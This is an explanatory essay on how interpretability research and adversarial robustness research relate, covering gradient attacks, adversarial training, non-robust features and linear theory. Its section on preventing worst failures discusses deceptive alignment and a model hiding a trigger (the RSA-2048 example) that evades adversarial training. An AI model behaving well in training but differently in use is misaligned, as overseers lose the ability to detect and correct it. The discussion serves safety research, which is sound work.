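# Do interpretability and adversarial robustness research share goals, and when do they conflict?

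## What each field tries to achieve and how it measures success

Interpretability and adversarial robustness are two branches of research on neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training examples. Because nobody writes the network's rules, people cannot simply read off why it gives a particular output or be sure how it will behave on an unfamiliar input. Interpretability research addresses the first problem by trying to make what a network computes understandable to people. Adversarial robustness research addresses an extreme case of the second by trying to keep the network's behaviour correct when an attacker chooses the input. Researchers disagree about whether progress in one field brings progress in the other, partly because "interpretability" and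 "robustness" each cover several different things.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled correctly. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption under the reprinted pictures in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

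The noise was not random. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. Goodfellow and colleagues computed this gradient and then moved every pixel value by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

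Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The procedure is called the fast gradient sign method.

Such a small change is enough partly because small shifts to many inputs add up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have average size m. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so at ε = 0.007 the sum moves by roughly a thousand times the average weight, although no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less, because the shifts mostly cancel.

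An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers must define "slightly" before they can claim to have defended against such inputs, and they do this in a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any error at all or one particular wrong label. The capability is usually a limit on the distance between the altered input and the original. In image work the most common limit is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Another, the ℓ2 ball, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker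 can at most send it inputs and see its outputs.

Researchers normally test against the white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a position paper on language models, says researchers should also specify the attacker's computing effort. Specifying these details matters because, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns, attack success rates measured under different threat models are not directly comparable.

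The ε-ball is an artificial threat, as Carlini and colleagues concede, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Someone writing malware can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its damage and evades the detector, and someone trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot can type anything. The case for using the ε-ball is that it permits exact claims, and that a model which fails against such tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. However, a model that withstands these changes may still fail against realistic attacks.

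### What robustness researchers want, and how they train for it

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying defences. The first is security. The second is worst-case testing. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas a determined adversary may find it directly. The third is scientific. Classifiers that match people on ordinary images fail when the images are changed in ways people do not notice, which suggests that the classifiers reach their answers quite differently from people. Researchers with this scientific motive are asking something close to an interpretability question, though those who only want a spam filter to withstand spammers need not ask it.

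The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs that have been perturbed, within a fixed bound, to maximise the model's loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

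The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation δ within the ball of radius ε can cause the current model on one image x with label y. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over images drawn from the data distribution D. The outer minimum means that training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that average. When ε = 0, this is ordinary training.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a random point in the ball, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Training then updates the parameters on the perturbed images instead of the originals.

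Robustness researchers report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified inputs, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated threat model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker shift each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient attack, 50.0% under an attack with seven smaller steps, and 45.8% under one with twenty.

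The network was the same in all three tests, and only the attack had improved. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, since an attack can miss errors. The risk of overestimating robustness is greatest with gradient masking, in which a model appears robust only because the gradients the attack relies on are uninformative.

Defences have improved a good deal since, but robust models are still less accurate on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. Under the same threat model, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the list has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. The list ends in 2024, so it may miss the newest defences. The comparison also includes robust and ordinary models of different designs.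 When Bunzel matched designs as closely as he could, the average gap in clean accuracy on this task shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points.

### What interpretability researchers look at

Interpretability has a less settled goal than adversarial robustness. Surveys often define it as the ability to explain or present a model in terms a person can understand, but there is no single agreed way to measure this. The field is easier to describe by the objects it works with.

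The simplest is the saliency map, a picture of how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a survey that connects the two fields, derive it from a straight-line approximation. Near an image x₀, the probability f_c that the model assigns to class c behaves like

$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + \nabla_x f_c(x_0)^{\top}(x - x_0)$$

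so the pixels with large entries in the gradient are those to which the output is most sensitive. Raw gradients tend to look like speckle, and researchers often average them over many nearby images to get a cleaner picture. Where the gradient itself looks to people like a meaningful part of the image, such as the outline of the animal, they speak of perceptually aligned gradients.

The gradient that one researcher displays as an explanation and the noise that another adds as an attack come from the same calculation, as Liu and colleagues point out. For the usual loss, L = −log f_c, where c is the correct class, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of f_c multiplied by −1/f_c, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The fast gradient attack keeps only the signs of the loss gradient.

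Other methods look inside the network. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, when it processes an input. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as fur or a curved edge. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Individual units mostly do not correspond to single features, as researchers had hoped they would. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

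A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for untangling them. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector a as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, each fᵢ ≥ 0 measures how active that feature is on the input, and b is a constant offset. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ. The penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. A researcher then looks at the inputs on which a feature is active and tries to name it. Even if the reconstruction is good, the name may not fit, or the original network may not use the feature in the way the name suggests.

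Researchers use two related tools for more modest goals. An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. A circuit is a set of units and connections that together produce some behaviour of the network, and a person is more likely to understand a circuit with fewer parts.

All of these methods take a trained network as it is. A concept bottleneck model is instead designed to be at least partly readable. It first predicts named concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then uses only those concepts to predict the label, such as the species of bird. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, note that the model depends heavily on its list of concepts and may perform badly if an important one is missing. They also object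 that the design makes only one layer interpretable. A reader can check how the model gets from concepts to the label, but the step from pixels to concepts is as opaque as in any other network.

### Faithful and human-meaningful explanations

An explanation can succeed in two ways, and much of the dispute about the two fields comes from confusing them. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model computes, while a human-meaningful one uses terms that people recognise, whether or not it is faithful. In its principles for explainable AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) separately asks that users can understand an explanation and that it correctly reflects the system's process.

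Either property can occur without the other. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, describe a test in which researchers replaced some of a network's parameters with random values and drew the saliency maps again. This changed what the network computed, but a few methods produced the same maps as before. Such maps may look sensible and still carry little information about the model. For the opposite case, Li and colleagues imagine two image classifiers, one that relies on parts of the object and one that relies on the background. A method could explain both faithfully, but people would find the first classifier easier to understand because it works more like they do.

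How closely interpretability and robustness are linked depends on how interpretability is defined. Pan and Zhang define it as a match between two systems. In their simplest version, a model is interpretable by a person on an input x if their outputs on x differ by less than some small δ. A stricter version also requires their intermediate steps to match. A person labels the altered panda image "panda" and the network labels it "gibbon", so the network is uninterpretable on that image by definition. If a model must meet the definition on attacked inputs too, robustness is part of what interpretability means, and finding the two together would not be an empirical finding.

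Faithfulness creates no such link. A researcher could work out exactly how the noise makes GoogLeNet output "gibbon", and the network would still be just as easy to fool. The correct explanation might even involve non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on normal data but that a small perturbation can reverse. People may have no words for these patterns.

### Choosing a measure

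The idea that robust networks are easier to interpret dates back to the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient attack. In it, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that adversarial training had made their network's weights "significantly more localized and interpretable". Their evidence was a picture of the weights before and after adversarial training. Testing the remark properly requires choosing a measure of robustness and a measure of interpretability, and each field has several.

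| Word | What it may refer to | How researchers can measure it | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The prediction | Robust accuracy, or the smallest perturbation that causes an error | Whether a stronger attack would succeed |
| Robustness | The explanation | How much a saliency map changes under a small perturbation that leaves the label alone | Whether the map was faithful to begin with |
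| Robustness | The internal concepts | How much concept scores or SAE features change under a small perturbation | Whether the final label holds too |
| Interpretability | Readable gradients | People's ratings, or the overlap between the map and the object | How the layers in between work |
| Interpretability | Nameable units | The share of units or features to which people can give a fitting name | Whether the output depends on them |
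| Interpretability | Short circuits | The number of parts needed to reproduce a behaviour | Whether a person can understand those parts |
| Interpretability | Predictability | How often people correctly guess the model's output on new inputs | Whether they know the reason for it |

Whether the two fields share goals therefore involves two questions. The first is whether their researchers want the same thing, which is open to argument because it depends on why someone wants a robust or interpretable model. The second is whether a change that improves one field's measure also improves the other's, which only proofs and experiments can settle. The answers can differ. For example, two researchers may both want a classifier that recognises pandas as people do, yet find that the training which raises robust accuracy leaves fewer units that anyone can name. The table has three measures in its upper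 part and four in its lower part, so the second question becomes twelve, one for each pair. Each has to be asked in both directions, because training for robustness may make gradients readable even if training for readable gradients does nothing for robustness.

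## Arguments for a shared goal and for separate goals

Some researchers say the two fields share a goal because both help prevent rare, serious failures. Others say so because both try to make networks respond to the same things people do. The two arguments rest on different kinds of robustness.

### Preventing the worst failures

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. He was mainly worried about malign failures, in which a system uses its abilities to do something actively harmful, rather than failures of competence. He described adversarial training, verification and interpretability as three ways to guard against malign failures.

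Adversarial training and verification both have gaps. In adversarial training, the adversary can miss some inputs on which the model fails. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, doubling the search time finds only about one more. Verification, which means proving that no input causes bad behaviour, needs a formal definition of bad behaviour. Nobody can write that definition for most of the behaviour that matters, and the proofs are hard to produce for large networks.

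Interpretability might help researchers see what would make a model fail without having to produce the input. Christiano hopes this is possible because training makes part of a network competent only by exercising it. Machinery capable of skilled harm must therefore run in some form on the training data, even if its trigger never occurs there. Once researchers understand the failure, they can construct suitable inputs and train on them. However, Christiano warned that many rounds of this might remove the failures researchers can understand and leave the ones they can't. The model would then look safe because the interpretability tool had stopped working on it, so the two methods can conflict even when they serve the same goal.

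*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) works out the combination in more detail, using an example of Christiano's. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes, and nobody has published its factors. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. The model can check for them by multiplying, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce the input. Adversarial training would never find the failure, yet the factors might become public after the model is released.

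Christiano's solution, which Hubinger formalised and extended, is to let the adversary describe a set of inputs, α, without producing any of them. "Inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048" would be enough. In Hubinger's version, training then penalises the model according to an estimate of the probability that it will behave unacceptably in use:

$$\Pr(\text{bad}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; \Pr(\alpha)\cdot \Pr(\text{bad} \mid \alpha)$$

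Here Pr(α) is the chance that such an input will turn up, and Pr(bad | α) is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Their product never exceeds the true probability of unacceptable behaviour, and equals it when α describes exactly the inputs that cause that behaviour. An overseer can't measure Pr(bad | α) by running the model, because nobody has the input, and so has to estimate it by examining the model's internals. This is why Hubinger calls transparency "the core problem" and gives the approach little chance without it.

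This is a good argument that interpretability could serve robustness, but it concerns a different kind of robustness from the one most experiments measure. Hubinger counts an honest mistake as acceptable, so a network that labels a panda "gibbon" could pass his test. Conversely, a network that withstood every perturbation in the ε-ball could still contain the RSA-2048 trigger, because adding hundreds of digits to an input is too large a change to fall within the ball. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) comes closer to Christiano's concern. The researchers looked for failures in a classifier that filtered text completions for descriptions of injuries, partly by giving human adversaries a tool to help them.

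### Casper's four links

Stephen Casper, who works on both subjects, called them "inextricably connected" in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He gave four links between them, and researchers could test each one:

1. More robust networks are more interpretable, and more interpretable networks are more robust. To test the first half, researchers would train networks of one design on the same data, with and without adversarial training, and compare them on an interpretability measure chosen beforehand. The second half needs its own experiment, in which they train for interpretability and then attack the result.
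2. Interpretability tools help people design adversarial examples. Attackers who have the tool should succeed more often, or with less effort, than equally skilled attackers who don't.
3. Adversarial examples help people interpret a model. People who have studied them should predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people who haven't.
4. Interpretability methods that analyse a network's mechanisms, and adversarial training that perturbs its activations instead of its inputs, are uniquely suited to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but would behave differently in use. Researchers can plant a hidden trigger in a model and see whether these methods find or remove it when ordinary tests fail.

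Only the first of these is a claim that the two properties increase and decrease together. Interpretability tools could be excellent for designing attacks even if the most interpretable networks were the easiest to fool. In that case, progress in interpretability would help attackers as well as defenders.

A successful attack is also weak evidence that anyone understands the model. The fast gradient method needs only a gradient, which a computer can calculate without anyone knowing which features the network uses. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Casper, gave an example of a more informative attack, from the board game Go. His colleagues trained a program that beats the best Go programs although it plays badly in general, and a decent human player can watch its games and copy the strategy. A person who can do that has learned something about the losing program, but people don't learn anything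 comparable from the noise on the panda picture.

Even if robustness and interpretability rise together, a third factor may cause both. For instance, the two might follow from any training method that keeps a network simpler or smoother. The claim that they are directly linked needs a mechanism, and a group at MIT proposed the most influential one.

### The argument from non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can recognise it. Some highly predictive patterns are too faint for people to see.

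They made this precise for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

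Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ above zero but does not meet the second for any γ.

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled to people. They took each image, picked a wrong class, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the wrong class and trained new networks on these relabelled images. They picked the wrong class at random in one version of the training set, and in the other they always used the same wrong class for a given true class, so every cat might be labelled "deer". They tested the new networks on ordinary, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10 and from a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

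| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Images perturbed towards a random class and labelled with it | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Images perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and labelled with it | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The strongest evidence is in the last row, where the network labelled 43.7% of the real CIFAR-10 images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. If it had learned only from the visible shapes in that training set, it would have called real cats deer. It must have learned from the faint patterns that the perturbations introduced, and those patterns must also help to identify real deer.

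In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last layer before the output. The altered image kept only the features of the original that the robust network used. An ordinary network trained on these altered images had good clean accuracy and considerable robust accuracy, although it had never trained on an attacked image. When they repeated the procedure with a non-robust network, the newly trained network again had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method.

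### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were initially sceptical and each reproduced the experiment with the misleading labels. The commenters mostly dispute what the result means.

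The perturbations may also add faint traces of visible features. A perturbation towards "aeroplane" might make a picture slightly bluer, and a network could learn from this that aeroplanes appear against blue skies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten features he had proved robust. Trained on the random-class images, it reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so robust features account for part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result.) Trained on the fixed-class images, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the leak doesn't explain the 43.7%.

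*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, ran it on the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which the labels carry information about the network that produced them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts this but says that the labels pass features from one network to the other. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and its successor will learn the same association. This reply is convincing, but it also shows that a network can learn from wrong labels using features people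 understand, such as a green background. Only the small size of the perturbations suggests that the features in the original experiment are hard for people to see.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed the most serious challenge. Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. Under an ℓ2 limit, these perturbations fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks. When he repeated the training experiment with them, clean accuracy was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% for ordinary attacks. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network rather than useful features of the data. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They had argued that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because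 useful non-robust features would remain.

Nakkiran's figures also complicate their claim that networks trained on the fixed-class images rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones. In his replication with ordinary ℓ2 attacks, the network predicted the true class 33.2% of the time and the class suggested by the misleading visible features 27.3%. With ℓ∞ attacks the order reversed, to 23.7% and 40.4%. How much a network prefers non-robust features seems to depend on the threat model that defines them.

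The definition of useful, non-robust features also has a problem, because it can include features that aren't mysterious. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although everything predictive in it is visible. Such mixtures can't explain the fixed-class result, however, because the attack would reverse only the useless part.

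Later papers differ on how alien non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that these features respond to small patterns that usually occur together with larger, more recognisable ones. If so, an attacker can fake the small pattern without the large one, and a person could describe the feature by referring to the large one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that non-robust features extracted from supervised classifiers are useful.

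### Consequences for interpretability

If non-robust features are part of what makes standard networks hard to interpret, adversarial training should help. The attacker can exploit these features during training, so the network has to rely more on features that survive changes too small for people to notice. People are more likely to recognise those features. This is a reason to think the fields share a goal in the second sense. Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, describes that goal as aligning a model's behaviour with human expectations, since interpretability research looks for mechanisms that match human concepts and robustness research tries to make models ignore changes that people would consider insignificant.

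A small experiment in the *Distill* discussion fits this view. Style transfer redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting by matching activations in an image network. It works well with VGG, an older network design, but fails with ordinary versions of the newer ResNet. Reiichiro Nakano found that it works with an adversarially trained ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then noticed that VGG's predictions are not much more robust than an ordinary ResNet's, but its first few layers are almost as robust as the adversarially trained ResNet's. The robustness of the early layers may therefore matter more than robust accuracy to how the images look to people.

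Ilyas and colleagues conclude from the same argument that explanations of a standard network cannot be both human-meaningful and faithful as long as the network relies on non-robust features. A saliency map cleaned up to show only ears and tails hides part of what such a network uses. Robust training doesn't solve this problem for someone who has to explain a network already in use, because it produces a different network. The new network may be easier to interpret, but it is usually less accurate on clean images. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict for a simple data distribution.

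How much of a standard network is uninterpretable depends on which concepts people accept in an explanation. Filan suggested to Casper that a pattern in mathematics can look random until someone finds a proof that explains it, and that non-robust features might be similar. Casper agreed that this was possible if researchers described networks using different basic concepts, perhaps particular perturbations. Such a description could be faithful, and a specialist might learn to follow it, but it would not use familiar concepts such as ears and tails.

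### A guarantee without understanding, and understanding without a guarantee

The case for separate goals is simpler. Certifying a network means proving that no perturbation within a stated bound changes its prediction, which can be done without knowing what the network has learned. Suppose a network gives each class a score, and someone proves that no score can change by more than K per unit of distance the image moves. If the highest score on an image exceeds the next by m, no perturbation smaller than m/(2K) can change the prediction. The proof uses only K and m, so it holds whether the network relies on fur, grass or features nobody has a name for.

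The opposite case is a model that people understand completely and can easily fool. One example is a classifier that receives 10,000 numbers, multiplies each by 0.01, adds them up and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose each number equals 0.03 times the true label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each number alone predicts the label barely better than chance. But the total averages 3 for the +1 class and −3 for the −1 class, with a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier is right 99.87% of the time.

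If an attacker shifts every input by 0.06 against the true label, a small change compared with the noise, the total moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.06 = 6. The average for the positive class falls from 3 to −3, the average for the negative class rises from −3 to 3, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The classifier fails even though its whole rule fits in a sentence and the explanation is both faithful and easy to follow.

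Goh's analysis of linear features, in which f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights a, shows why many weak inputs produce this result:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term on the right is the feature's usefulness, and the second is how much an attacker can reduce it. For an attacker who can shift each input by at most ε, ‖a‖∗ is the sum of the absolute weights, while ‖a‖_Σ measures how much the weighted sum varies over the data. Using all 10,000 inputs instead of one raises the usefulness from 0.03 to about 0.95, but the possible reduction grows by the same factor, from 0.06 to about 1.90.

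Better training would not fix this classifier's weakness. Shifting every input by 0.06 turns the data for one class into exactly the data for the other, so no classifier could be right on more than half of the attacked inputs on average. Someone who knows the rule can work this out beforehand and keep the classifier away from attackers. Christiano hopes to get this sort of warning from interpretability, but the warning does not make the classifier any harder to fool.

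## Mathematical results linking robustness to readable gradients

The easily fooled classifier with 10,000 inputs is linear, since it outputs the sign of a weighted sum. Linear classifiers are the only case in which robustness and the readability of the gradient are provably the same quantity, at least on one definition of "readable". Theorists have tried to prove similar results for neural networks, but each attempt needs its own assumptions about the data or the network.

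### The linear identity and why it weakens

Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x with w = (3, 4) and outputs the score's sign, +1 or −1. For the input x = (2, 1), the score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero, and the shortest path to it runs in the direction opposite to w. Because w has length 5, each unit of movement in that direction lowers the score by 5, so the boundary is 2 units away, at (0.8, −0.6). An attacker whose perturbation must be shorter than 2 can't change the output.

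Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a saliency map matches its image with a quantity they call alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the input and the gradient of the score f entry by entry and adding the products. For a linear classifier the gradient is w, so the alignment is 10/5 = 2, the same as the distance to the boundary. The two are equal for every input because both formulas reduce to the length of x times the cosine of its angle with w. Here x has length √5, about 2.24, so no linear classifier of this form can put the boundary further than that from x. A classifier reaches this limit only if its gradient is proportional to x, which makes its saliency map a copy of the image.

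High alignment and an explanation people can follow are different things. The 10,000-input classifier's rule fits in a sentence, yet its gradient is almost perpendicular to a typical input, which has length 100 but lies only about 3 from the boundary. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating the two. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, the black pixels have the value zero and add nothing to the product of image and gradient. Correctly marking where ink is missing therefore does not increase a saliency map's alignment, even though missing ink helps distinguish a 3 from an 8.

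The identity already fails if the classifier adds a constant to its score. With a constant of −5, the score in the example drops to 5 and the distance to 1, while the alignment stays at 2. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Such a network is linear plus a constant in a small region around each input. Etmann and colleagues proved that

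$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) \;+\; \|x\|\cdot\left\|\frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right\| \;+\; \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

The left side is the distance to the boundary, estimated by assuming the network stays linear all the way there, which it usually does not. The middle term on the right arises because people look at g, the gradient of the winning class's score, but the boundary depends on g†, the gradient of the winning score minus its closest rival's. The last term comes from the constants, β†. If a network has no constants, this term vanishes, and the estimated distance exactly equals the alignment computed from g†.

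This is only an upper bound, so a large distance requires a large alignment or large correction terms, but a small distance is consistent with any value of either. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves a related upper bound for networks that are linear plus a constant around the input. For these networks, the distance is at most ‖x‖ + λ, where λ limits the size of the constants relative to the gradients.

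Etmann and colleagues tested how well the identity holds in practice by training networks with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss, varying the penalty to get different levels of robustness. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness. On MNIST it rose and then levelled off, as the constants came to dominate the score differences. But within a single ImageNet network, they found no visible correlation between an image's distance from the boundary and its alignment. The product of image and gradient was centred near zero, so about half the gradients pointed away from the image, and a higher median alignment meant only that the products were more spread out. The results support a claim about averages across networks, but a network's robustness on a particular image is no reason to trust its saliency map for that image.

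### One strong feature and many weak ones

Alignment treats a readable gradient as one that resembles the image. A gradient can also be readable because it is short, with only a few entries that matter. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a problem in which robust training produces exactly that. It is the 10,000-input problem with one strong input added. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

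$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong input x₁ matches the label with probability p, say 0.95. The d weak inputs are the same noisy inputs as before, with η = 0.03 and d = 10,000, so their average still gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, linear or not. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

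$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can shift each input by 2η or more. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the ceiling is 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

The reason is again that this shift makes the weak inputs look as they would for the opposite label. On clean data, the strong input and the weak inputs indicate different labels about 5% of the time, and in those cases the strong input is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it must follow the weak inputs in at least four-fifths of these disagreements. After the attack, disagreements make up 95% of the data, and the weak inputs are wrong. The classifier can't distinguish these cases from the clean disagreements, so it follows the strong input at most a fifth of the time, which limits its accuracy under attack to a fifth of 95%, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the same reasoning gives a limit of 76%.

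Adversarial training resolves the conflict in favour of the strong input. As in Goh's formula, the attacker's power over a linear classifier grows with the sum of its absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Training against the attack therefore minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]$$

plus a penalty on the length of w. A unit of weight on a weak input adds 0.03 to the correct label's score on average, but an attacker with ε = 0.06 can take away 0.06, so the best weight is zero. A unit of weight on the strong input adds 0.9 and costs the same 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier uses x₁ alone, with clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

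This robust classifier is easier to explain than the ordinary one because a single input determines every decision, so its saliency map has only one non-zero entry. An explanation of the ordinary classifier's decision has to account for 10,000 small contributions. The robust classifier is less accurate on clean data, with an error rate of 5% instead of less than 1%. Counting the inputs that matter slightly overstates the robust classifier's advantage in interpretability, because the ordinary classifier can also be described briefly, as "average the weak inputs". That description works only because the mathematical model makes all those inputs alike, which real pixels are not.

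Tsipras and colleagues checked the pattern on MNIST with linear classifiers that tell fives from sevens. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1%. The sum of absolute weights fell from 41.1 to 13.7. (Their test figures for the robust classifier, 70.05% on clean images and 74.65% on attacked ones, can't both be right, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.) They also trained an ordinary classifier on only the few pixels most correlated with the label, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. At least for this simple task, then, shortening the explanation by limiting the classifier to a few pixels was enough to make it robust.

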